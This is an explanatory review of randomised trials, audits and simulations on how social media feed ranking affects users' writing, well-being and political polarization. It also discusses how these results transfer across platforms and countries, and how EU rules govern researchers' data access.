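For one week in January 2012, Facebook showed some randomly selected users fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones. Scientific American's *Facebook Emotions Are Contagious* reports that the trial covered 689,003 people who viewed Facebook in English.

Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, people who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, while people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. Coviello and colleagues' rainfall study supports the same conclusion, but it depends on assumptions about the weather and the trial does not.

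The effects were very small. According to The Society Pages, the researchers acknowledged this but argued that across all of Facebook the effects would still amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional status updates a day. The Society Pages also points out that such a large sample makes a statistically significant result more likely. If Facebook had divided the users evenly into four groups, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations between two of them. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen user from the higher-scoring group would outscore one from the other group 50.3% of the time.

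The trial measured only the words people posted, so it is better evidence about language than about feelings. The researchers concluded that people had come to feel their friends' emotions, but someone whose friends all seem gloomy may decide not to post about a promotion, even if they are just as happy about it.

The Facebook study also caused an outcry. Bit by Bit describes two main objections: that users had consented only by accepting Facebook's standard terms of service, and that the study had not gone through meaningful ethical review by a third party. The journal that published the study later printed a note of concern about informed consent and users' opportunity to opt out.

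### How a browser extension changes a feed

Independent researchers have since developed a method that needs no help from the platform and relies on volunteers. Each volunteer installs a browser extension, a small program that can change a web page before the user sees it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe how theirs worked on Facebook, Reddit and X:

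1. When the user opens a feed, the extension collects a batch of posts, typically a few dozen, that the platform has already ranked.
2. It sends their text to the researchers' server.
3. Classifiers there score each post for qualities such as compassion or insult.
4. The server reorders, removes or adds posts, and returns the new list after half a second.
5. The browser shows the new list, with advertisements and posts without text in their original places.

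The control group's posts went through the same server and came back in their original order. Both groups therefore waited the same one or two seconds, so the delay cannot explain a difference between them. Simpler extensions only hide posts, and the posts below move up to fill the gap.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outer Limits* that researchers who rerank real feeds can choose which posts people see but cannot control the wording, and that every participant's feed contains different posts. If hostile posts tend to be about immigration, for example, moving them down the feed also reduces how much people read about immigration.

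These extensions do not work in phone apps, which weakens the treatment. Suppose an extension removes 90% of hostile posts on a computer, and someone does 60% of their browsing there. If the phone feed stays the same, this person still sees 46% of the usual number of hostile posts (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1).

The need for a computer also affects who takes part. Stray and colleagues accepted only people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) report in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* that their participants did 61% of their Facebook browsing on a computer, compared with an estimated 35–40% for Facebook traffic in general. Participants must also be willing to let researchers record what they see. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and entered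 the analysis.

The weaker treatment makes effects look smaller than they would if the whole feed changed. The selection of participants could bias the results in either direction, because nobody knows whether phone-only users would respond differently.

### Fewer toxic posts, less toxic writing

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether seeing toxic posts makes people write them. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install an extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension recorded everyone's feeds for two weeks, then hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks without telling them. It hid any text that a classifier predicted at least 30% of readers would find toxic. This removed 7% of posts, comments and replies, and lowered the average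 toxicity score of what remained by 73% compared with the control group.

The average toxicity of participants' own posts and comments, which the extension never hid, fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This is the clearest randomised evidence that what people see on social media changes how they write. The 2024 Bluesky trial of three feeds found no significant change in participants' posting, but it was too imprecise to rule out an effect this large.

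If most of a user's posts score close to zero for toxicity, a few insults account for much of their average score. The average can then fall by 30% because the user writes fewer insults, even if their other posts are no more polite. Users may have written fewer insults because they saw fewer to answer, since the extension hid toxic comments and replies as well as posts. Someone who is rude only to rude people would then write fewer insults without any change in habits.

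Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing replies with posts that start a conversation. They could also examine tweets sent from phones, where the extension hid nothing. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues knew which tweets came from phones and used this to check that people had not moved their posting to phones.

Hiding toxic posts also reduced how much people used the platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and an index of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 SD. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, where they may have seen some toxic posts instead.

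Before the extension hid anything, the posts that the platforms supplied to the treatment group were still as toxic as those shown to the control group. According to a co-author's summary in ProMarket, removing the toxic posts left the shares of 26 topic categories, including politics and sport, virtually unchanged. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to users seeing a smaller share of political posts.

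This trial can be used to estimate how much ranking affects the tone of people's writing. On Twitter, a 73% cut in the toxicity people saw led to a 25% fall in the toxicity of what they wrote, about a third as much. Morosini and colleagues found 39% more toxic posts in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one, so switching to the chronological feed would cut the number of toxic posts people see by about 28%. If writing responds in proportion, users' own posts would become about 10% less toxic. The estimate is rough because it combines human users in 2022 with automated accounts in 2024, and the two studies measured toxicity differently.

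### Perceived hostility and well-being

In their later trial, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether seeing fewer insults leads someone to think that people in general are less hostile. The trial ran on Facebook, X and Reddit in two waves, one before the 2024 American presidential election and one in mid-2025. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 entered the main analysis. The extension reduced the toxic share of what they saw from 7.8% to less than 0.1%.

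The researchers described six cases of discrimination and asked participants how often such things happen. They also asked how much of a bonus payment strangers had given to charity. Six weeks without toxic posts hardly changed the answers to either question. By contrast, users of the engagement-based feed in the Bluesky trial thought their network was more hostile to the other party. That question was about people on Bluesky, whereas the discrimination and charity questions were about everyday life and strangers. A feed may change what people believe about other users without changing their view of society.

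Hiding toxic posts worsened participants' mental health, though the researchers had reasons to think it could either help or harm. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD compared with the control group. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12.1 percentage points, from 31%. Symptoms did not rise among the part of the control group that had the same proportion of posts hidden at random, so the loss of posts alone does not explain the effect.

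The researchers explain this by suggesting that toxic posts often contain news about what friends and political allies are arguing about. Symptoms rose more among people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary users than by celebrities or organisations, and most of the hidden political posts that took a side supported the participant's side. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, but that estimate comes from only about 170 people, because the researchers added the loneliness questions after the first wave had finished its six-week survey.

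The analysis includes fewer than half of those who enrolled, though dropout rates were similar in both groups. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had many more participants and found no effect on well-being. However, its five rankings moved, replaced or added posts, and only one was designed to push toxic posts down. The finding of harm to mental health needs to be replicated before platforms base decisions on it.

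### Hostile posts and warmth towards the other party

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile political posts affect how people feel about the other party. Their 2024 paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, was published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They recruited Democratic and Republican X users whose feeds were at least 5% political and told them to use X only in a browser.

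A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. About 11% of the posts in participants' usual feeds met this standard.

Participants saw their usual feed for three days, and then the extension changed the treatment groups' feeds for seven days. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts so far down that people would see them only after a lot of scrolling. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the user's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

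| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

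Both experiments produced the expected change, which is good evidence that the content of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their use of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Removing nearly all the hostile posts warmed people by about as much as adding 23% more cooled them. If the effect were proportional to the number of hostile posts, adding 23% would cool people by only about half a degree. The confidence interval includes an effect that small, so the estimate of 2.5 degrees may be too high. The added posts may also have had more influence than the usual ones because they came from the participant's own side.

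The effect on anger had faded by the final survey, the day after the experiment ended. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasts. The trial also found no significant change in how many posts and replies participants wrote, though this count doesn't measure their tone.

These results may help explain why trials that replaced the whole ranking found no change in affective polarization. Morosini and colleagues found 32% more polarizing posts in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one, so switching the ranking off would remove about 24% of them. If warmth changes in proportion to exposure, and a 91% cut had a 2.1-degree effect, a 24% cut would have an effect of about 0.6 degrees. With an SD of 20 degrees, that is 0.03 SD, well below the 0.12 SD that Nyhan and colleagues could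 rule out in their Facebook trial. The two studies defined their categories of posts differently, so this estimate is rough.

Slanted content may matter less than hostile content. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) tested slanted video recommendations in experiments modelled on YouTube and found that short-term exposure had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues class this work with studies of simulated platforms, whose results may not hold in ordinary use. The experiments were also too short to show what years of recommendations might do. But Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources in real Facebook feeds for three months and found no significant effect on attitudes.

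### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether rankings designed to reduce hostility would work over a longer period. Stray and colleagues used five rankings, three selected through a competition judged by experts and two they chose themselves. They randomly assigned each of the 9,386 participants to one of the five rankings or to a control group, and collected data from September 2024 to February 2025.

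| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down posts with insults or moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes, such as liberals taking conservative positions | Not significant |
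| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones a language model expects to interest both parties' supporters | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 news sources with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Participants felt warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own. The team compares the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees reported by Piccardi and colleagues and sees signs of a replicable result. But Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. The comparable figure in the Challenge is smaller than 1.5 degrees because it excludes the cooling towards participants' own party.

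The evidence for this effect is not strong. The team planned to test ten main outcomes. Even if the rankings had affected none of them, there would be a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, assuming the outcomes were independent. All five rankings appeared to reduce polarization, which is reassuring, but they were all compared with the same control group. If polarization rose in that group by chance, all five rankings would seem to reduce polarization more than they did.

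Most other outcomes did not change significantly, including empathy with the other party, support for political violence and beliefs about the other party's support for it. Knowledge of the news did not improve, even among people whose feeds had extra news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Their daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The team announced the results under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that use fell on two of the three platforms, although the total hardly changed.

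Stafford also takes the results as a sign that the platforms' default rankings polarize people. The trial cannot show this, because it had no group with a chronological feed. Adding news from varied sources might reduce polarization in a chronological feed too.

Stray and colleagues attribute the contrast with Meta's 2020 trials mostly to the different rankings tested. The results may not conflict, because an effect of 0.027 SD is far too small for Nyhan and colleagues to have ruled out. Stray's team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would also apply on phones and give politicians and journalists a reason to write differently. That is plausible, but a trial that changes only volunteers' feeds cannot test it.

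The trial collected data for six months, but the last survey of attitudes took place in mid-January 2025, three to four months after the rankings changed, and only 3,739 people completed it. The findings on beliefs are therefore based on fewer people and a shorter period than the headline figures indicate, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

The trial could add much more to the evidence on language, because the extension recorded 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote. The team had not analysed any of this text when it announced its results. It plans to report the toxicity of users' own posts in a companion study, which does not appear to be out yet. That study could show whether moving toxic posts down the feed also makes people write less toxic posts, since the trial had over 12 times as many participants as the one that hid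 toxic posts.

### Effects measured in "years of polarization"

Piccardi and colleagues describe their two effects as equivalent to about 3 and 3.6 years of change in affective polarization in the United States. Stray and colleagues give about two and a half years for theirs. They divide the effect by the average yearly rise over the past four decades:

years = 1.5 degrees ÷ 0.6 degrees a year = 2.5

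The 1.5-degree result is about 6% of the 24 degrees by which the gap widened over the four decades. It sounds large mainly because the gap widened by only 0.6 degrees a year. About half of the four decades came before Facebook existed, so the comparison does not show how much of the rise feeds caused.

The same calculation makes short-lived effects look large. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which attempts to reduce polarization, mostly one-off exercises, moved people by an average of 5.4 degrees. That would equal nine years of polarization, but the team notes in its announcement that these effects wear off. It describes the effects of a ranking change as "permanent, and potentially compounding". A platform could keep a new ranking permanently, but neither trial showed that the effect grows with time.

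Converting the effect to years also hides its uncertainty. Piccardi and colleagues' confidence interval for the group that saw fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Their comparison implies a rate of about 0.7 degrees a year, so the interval corresponds to between about two and a half months and nearly six years of change.

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.027 SD means that a randomly chosen person given one of the Challenge's new rankings would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person in the control group 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings had no effect.

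## How far the results carry to other platforms, countries and years

Most of the randomised trials of feed ranking recruited American users between 2020 and 2025, and most ran on Facebook or X. Each result comes from one version of a ranking, one group of users and a few months of news. How well it carries over to another platform, country or year depends on how similar these conditions are there.

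### What has to be alike

Two feeds that both rank posts by engagement can still promote different posts, because they may weight each kind of engagement differently. X gave replies a weight of 13.5 in 2023 and 5 in 2026, so a trial of the 2023 ranking tested a version that favored posts likely to start an argument more than the 2026 version does. Gauthier and colleagues say their results also depend on the platform owner's preferences.

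The effect of switching off a feed's algorithm also depends on how many of its posts come from strangers. In the 2023 X trial, people followed accounts they had found through the ranked feed, which may be why switching the ranking off changed so little. Users of the Indian video app that Kalra studied rarely follow each other, so switching off personalisation there should remove more of the algorithm's influence.

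How much a ranking rule changes a feed depends on which posts are available. Suppose a rule makes posts expressing outrage twice as likely to appear as other posts. In a calm month, when 5% of the available posts express outrage, they will make up 9.5% of the feed, an increase of 4.5 percentage points. In an angrier month, when 20% do, they will make up 33%, an increase of 13 points.

Users can respond differently to similar changes in their feeds. X's ranking raised the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%), but opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents. An audit of another platform could therefore find a large change in exposure among users who are mostly not open to the message.

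Both the results and their interpretation depend on the political context. Leaving Facebook reduced polarization before the 2018 midterm elections but had almost no effect on it before the 2020 presidential election. In the X trial, inflation, immigration and crime counted as Republican priorities. In a country where the left campaigns on inflation, a feed that made people worry about prices would not count as moving them to the right.

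The comparison feed also varies between trials, so turning off the ranking changes what people read in different ways. Switching to a chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook in 2020, and more posts from news organisations on X in 2023.

One way to carry a result across is to split it into two parts:

effect elsewhere = change in exposure there × response to each unit of exposure

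Researchers can use a new audit to measure how much hostile content a platform's feed shows, but they have to take the effect of that content on users from an existing trial. Piccardi and colleagues' two experiments on X give very different estimates of that effect. When hostile posts' share of the feed fell by 10 percentage points, people warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees, or about 0.2 degrees per point. When the share rose by 2.5 points, they cooled by 2.5 degrees, or about 1 degree per point. On a platform where 2% of posts are hostile, removing them all would therefore warm people by anywhere from 0.4 to 2 degrees, depending on which experiment's estimate is used.

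### What the 4.7-point effect would mean for all of X

The X trial's 4.7-point rise in Republican priorities comes from the 24% of participants who had started with the chronological feed. Suppose X moved all such users to the ranked feed and they responded like those in the trial, while the other 76%, who already had it, stayed as they were. The average across all users would rise by:

0.24 × 4.7 + 0.76 × 0 ≈ 1.1 points

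The trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 8.7 points becomes 0.2 to 2.1.

The 1.1 points are the effect of giving the ranked feed to the 24% of users who were not already using it. The ranking's total effect is the difference between X with everyone on the ranked feed and X if nobody had ever used it, so it also includes any earlier effect on the other 76%. If the ranking had shifted those users by 4.7 points when they first used it, the total effect would be 4.7 points. If it had shifted them by half as much, the total would be 0.76 × 2.35 + 1.1 = 2.9 points, and if it had never affected them, the total would be 1.1 points. We cannot tell from the trial how large the earlier effect was, because nobody surveyed those users before they had the ranked feed.

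Data from people who switched the ranking off cannot fill this gap either, because the data would look the same whether the ranking had a lasting effect or none.

Even the 1.1 points apply only to fairly active users. The researchers excluded 3,434 of the 13,265 people YouGov contacted for not using X at least several times a month, and they expect smaller effects among such infrequent users.

### Whether the differences follow platform, outcome or design

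The table shows effects in standard deviations where possible. The figure for Piccardi and colleagues assumes an SD of 20 degrees.

| Study | Platform, country, year | Design | Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, US, 2023 | Audit: ranked against chronological feed | Anger in tweets shown | +0.47 |
| Pal and colleagues | Bluesky, no single country, 2023–24 | Matching: engaged with a feed or not | Closeness to the feed's style | +0.27 to +0.43 |
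| Germano and colleagues | Facebook, Italy, 2018 | Natural experiment: new ranking for everyone | Non-moderate political position | +0.10 |
| Germano and colleagues | Facebook, US, 2018 | Same | Same | +0.19 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Facebook, US, 2018 | Trial: leaving for four weeks | Political polarization | −0.16 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, US, 2020 | Trial: leaving for six weeks | Issue and affective polarization | Close to 0 |
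| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, US, 2020 | Trial: ranking off | Affective polarization | Not significant |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, US, 2020 | Trial: fewer like-minded sources | Eight political attitudes | Below 0.12 either way |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, US, 2023 | Trial: ranking on | Views on policy and current events | +0.12 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, US, 2023 | Trial: ranking on | Affective polarization and partisanship | 0.00 |
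| Gauthier and colleagues | X, US, 2023 | Trial: ranking off | Views on policy and current events | +0.02 |
| Kalra | Video app, India, 2023 | Trial: personalisation off | Political attitudes | Not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, US, 2024 | Trial: fewer hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party | About +0.1 |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, US, 2024–25 | Trial: five new rankings | Affective polarization | −0.03 |

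The outcome measured explains much of the variation in the estimates. The largest estimates are for what people see and how they write, and the smallest are for how they feel about the parties. Some of this gap comes from the scale, since a standard deviation of anger among tweets is a different unit from a standard deviation of opinion among people. But the X trial shows the same pattern without that problem, since the same switch of feed changed participants' views but not their affective polarization.

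Platform explains less of the variation in results. The Facebook results alone range from about zero to 0.19 SD, and the two trials that paid people to leave Facebook had different results even though they took place in the same country only two years apart.

The influence of study design is harder to judge. The American estimate for Facebook's 2018 update is the largest effect on political views in the table, but the update was not randomly assigned, so hidden differences between Facebook users and other people could have inflated the estimate. The effect could also be real and larger than those in the trials because the update reached every user, while each randomised trial changed the feeds of only a small fraction. No other study in the table covers a platform-wide change, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

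Only one trial in the table turned a ranking on for people who had not been using it. Its positive result could therefore be due to the platform (X), the period (summer 2023) or the fact that the ranking was turned on rather than off. Repeating the trial on a second platform would help to tell which.

### What changes when everyone's feed changes

According to *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026), research on platforms has mostly studied how they distribute information to citizens. Trials that give a few people a new feed also take this approach, because everyone else keeps posting as before.

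If a platform changed every feed, users' responses would affect one another. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' first trial implies that people's writing on Twitter becomes about 0.34% less toxic for each 1% cut in the toxicity of what they see. Suppose a new ranking cuts the toxicity of feeds by 10%. In a small trial, participants' writing would become 3.4% less toxic. If everyone had the new ranking, the posts available to it would also be 3.4% less toxic, which would make feeds milder again and lower the toxicity of people's writing by a further 1.2%, and so on. The total fall would be:

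3.4% ÷ (1 − 0.34) ≈ 5.2%

This is about one and a half times the effect in the trial. The calculation assumes that ordinary users write everything in the feed and always respond in the same proportion, so the true multiplier is probably smaller.

Creators would also have more reason to adapt if a whole platform changed its ranking. Suppose readers with a new ranking give a politician's outraged posts half as many likes. In a trial that includes 1% of the politician's readers, total likes would fall by 0.5%, too little for anyone to notice, but they would fall by half if the whole platform adopted the ranking. Judging by the tweet histories Brady and colleagues studied, ordinary users would probably react little. Parties and publishers may react more strongly because they have staff who watch these numbers.

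Platform-wide effects can also be smaller than a trial implies. People who want hostile posts may go elsewhere, as some of the Indian users did, which would make the platform milder without changing what they read overall.

To measure such effects, researchers would have to randomise groups instead of individuals, for example by giving a new ranking to whole communities whose members mostly read each other's posts. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, include communities among the units an experiment could randomise, but note that researchers have limited control over who gets which treatment on closed platforms.

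### A simulation of Twitter in Italy

A simulation can change everyone's feed at once. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, built one in October 2026 from Italian Twitter data for 2018 to 2022. The data contain tweets by 583 politicians, parties and news outlets, which they call leaders, and other users' retweets of them. They do not show what users saw, so the model has to infer it:

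expected retweets of a leader = posts the user sees × leader's share of those posts × chance of a retweet

The first two terms describe exposure. A user who retweeted more last month sees more posts this month, and a leader's share of those posts rises with how often the leader posts and how popular the leader is with users who have similar habits. This popularity stands in for the recommender system. The last term describes engagement, which depends on how many of the leader's posts the user retweeted last month. Six parameters control the strength of these relationships, and the researchers fitted them separately for each month.

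To simulate a chronological feed, they left the engagement term alone and changed exposure. Each user now saw only leaders they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how much each leader posted. Average retweets fell by 1.5 per user a month, while users spread their attention more evenly. The model measures this with the effective number of leaders:

effective number = 1 ÷ Σ (share of a user's retweets that go to each leader)²

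Someone who gives 80% of their retweets to one leader and 20% to another has an effective number of 1.5, and an equal split gives 2. The chronological feed raised the average effective number by about one leader, out of the 75 to 90 in each month's data. Segregation, the degree to which leaders' audiences form separate clusters, fell in every run. Even when only 10% of users had the chronological feed, it fell in 86% of runs.

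Pisani and colleagues also simulated two ways of changing how people respond to misinformation: videos that warn about manipulation, and prompts to think about accuracy. Neither had much effect on segregation. They conclude that changing what users see affects the structure of the debate more, but the comparison was uneven because the warnings and prompts affected only posts by untrustworthy leaders (99 of the 583), while the chronological feed affected posts by all 583.

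Some of the chronological feed's advantage may come from an assumption in the model. Users have zero probability of retweeting a leader they did not retweet the month before, so a ranked feed can never lead them to a new account. On X, the discovery of new accounts is the leading explanation for the ranking's lasting effect. A real ranking that sometimes led people to retweet leaders from another camp would reduce segregation, but the model cannot capture this effect.

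The model also leaves out both platform-wide effects. It assumes that leaders post exactly what they posted in reality and that one user's new behaviour never changes another user's feed. The simulation therefore describes the debate as a whole by adding up separate individual responses.

The researchers tested the model on how the debate changed from month to month. It predicted retweets better than an assumption of no change in 54 of 55 months, failing only in March 2020, when the pandemic reached Italy. Simulated segregation also rose and fell with real segregation (correlation 0.61). These tests are encouraging, but they compare ordinary months with each other, so they don't show that the model can predict what a different feed would do. The 86% also reflects only chance within the model, not whether the model's assumptions are right.

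Its users are also unusual, because the analysis includes only people who retweeted at least one leader in every month of a year. That left between 7,393 and 9,432 users, while between 60,267 and 370,322 accounts in the full data retweeted a leader in any given month. Even if these users' retweets became less segregated, their opinions could stay the same.

### Other countries, other languages and short video

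The Italian data are still valuable because American studies dominate this research. Most American studies give each person or post a single score from left to right, which is harder to do in a country with many parties. Pisani and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring which leaders share an audience.

In 2023, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues published the broadest comparison between countries, a systematic review of nearly 500 studies. In autocracies and emerging democracies, studies often linked digital media to more political participation and information consumption. Links to populism, polarization and lower trust were more pronounced in established democracies.

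The review covers digital media in general, so the contrast is weak evidence about ranking. Where a government controls newspapers and television, any uncensored website adds information, however it orders its posts. This fits Guriev and colleagues' finding that mobile internet reduced approval of the government only where the government did not censor the internet. An American estimate of the effect of ranking could therefore be too high or too low for an autocracy.

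Measures of language also transfer poorly between languages. Pal and colleagues found that Bluesky users who engaged with a feed wrote "I" less and "they" more. Italian and Spanish speakers usually leave these pronouns out because the verb ending shows who is meant, so the same word counts would miss much of such a change. Toxicity thresholds also need adjusting. A researcher who applied Avalle and colleagues' threshold to Hindi posts, instead of the lower one Kalra chose, could wrongly conclude that Hindi feeds are more polite than English ones.

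Short video is now a large part of social media, but most studies of it are audits of what automated accounts receive, and some of these can classify only videos in English. Luo and colleagues' Chinese experiment measured viewing, not opinions. Kalra's trial is the main exception, since it measured both sharing and political attitudes. Effects on users' writing are harder to study, because most people who watch short videos write little beyond occasional comments, and those who comment may differ from those who only watch.

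### Closed platforms and the European rules

Repeating old studies in new places would answer many of these questions, but researchers have lost some of the tools those studies used. X ended free academic access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Milli and colleagues used Twitter's interface to collect chronological feeds, and the study of political content on Facebook pages relied on CrowdTangle, so anyone repeating either study now needs another data source.

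The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get data from platforms that reach at least 10% of the EU's population. The EU added Reddit to its list of these platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40(12) covers public data. Article 40(4) covers data that platforms keep private, which could include records of what users saw, but only for researchers vetted by national regulators.

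Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for access to platforms' private data under the EU's Digital Services Act by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports, from a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, that they had approved none by mid-September. Applicants must study a risk to the EU as a whole and apply separately for each platform, which makes comparisons between platforms especially slow. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own tests of new features. These could be the most useful records, because platforms may already have tested the same ranking change on random groups of users in many countries.

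Access to public data has advanced further, partly through enforcement. The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failures on researchers' access. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to provide free access and to stop banning eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. X has six months to carry out the plan, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), although an advisory board of national regulators had found it insufficient. X is challenging the fine in court, and the American government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

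Even researchers with access to the platforms' research interfaces get incomplete data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) compared what Instagram and TikTok showed automated accounts during the 2024 American election and the 2025 German election with what those interfaces returned. Instagram's interface left out 49% of the posts because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok's interface supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends with a post. Much of the missing information concerned the platforms' own decisions, such as whether they had demoted a post, which is what researchers studying ranking most need to know.

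The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not use profiling, so researchers could pay European users to switch feeds without asking the platform, as Gauthier and colleagues did in the United States. But this feed need not be chronological. If it showed everyone the most popular posts, for example, the comparison would differ from the American one. Most users would also start with the personalised feed, so such trials would mainly measure the effect of switching it off.

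### Experiments on open platforms

On open platforms such as Bluesky, researchers can build the ranking themselves. Condom-Tibau and colleagues explain that outsiders can replace parts of these systems, including the feed, the app and the moderation, while people keep using the real network. A team in another country could run the same ranking code a year later. If the results differed, the team could rule out a hidden change in the algorithm as the cause, which no study of X or Facebook can be sure of doing.

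Bluesky also shares its technology, the AT Protocol, with newer networks such as W Social and Mu Social, so researchers could in principle test the same ranking on several networks at once and see how much the result depends on the users and the posts available. The main drawback is that people who join a small network and agree to use a researcher's feed may respond differently from the hundreds of millions who use their app's default feed.
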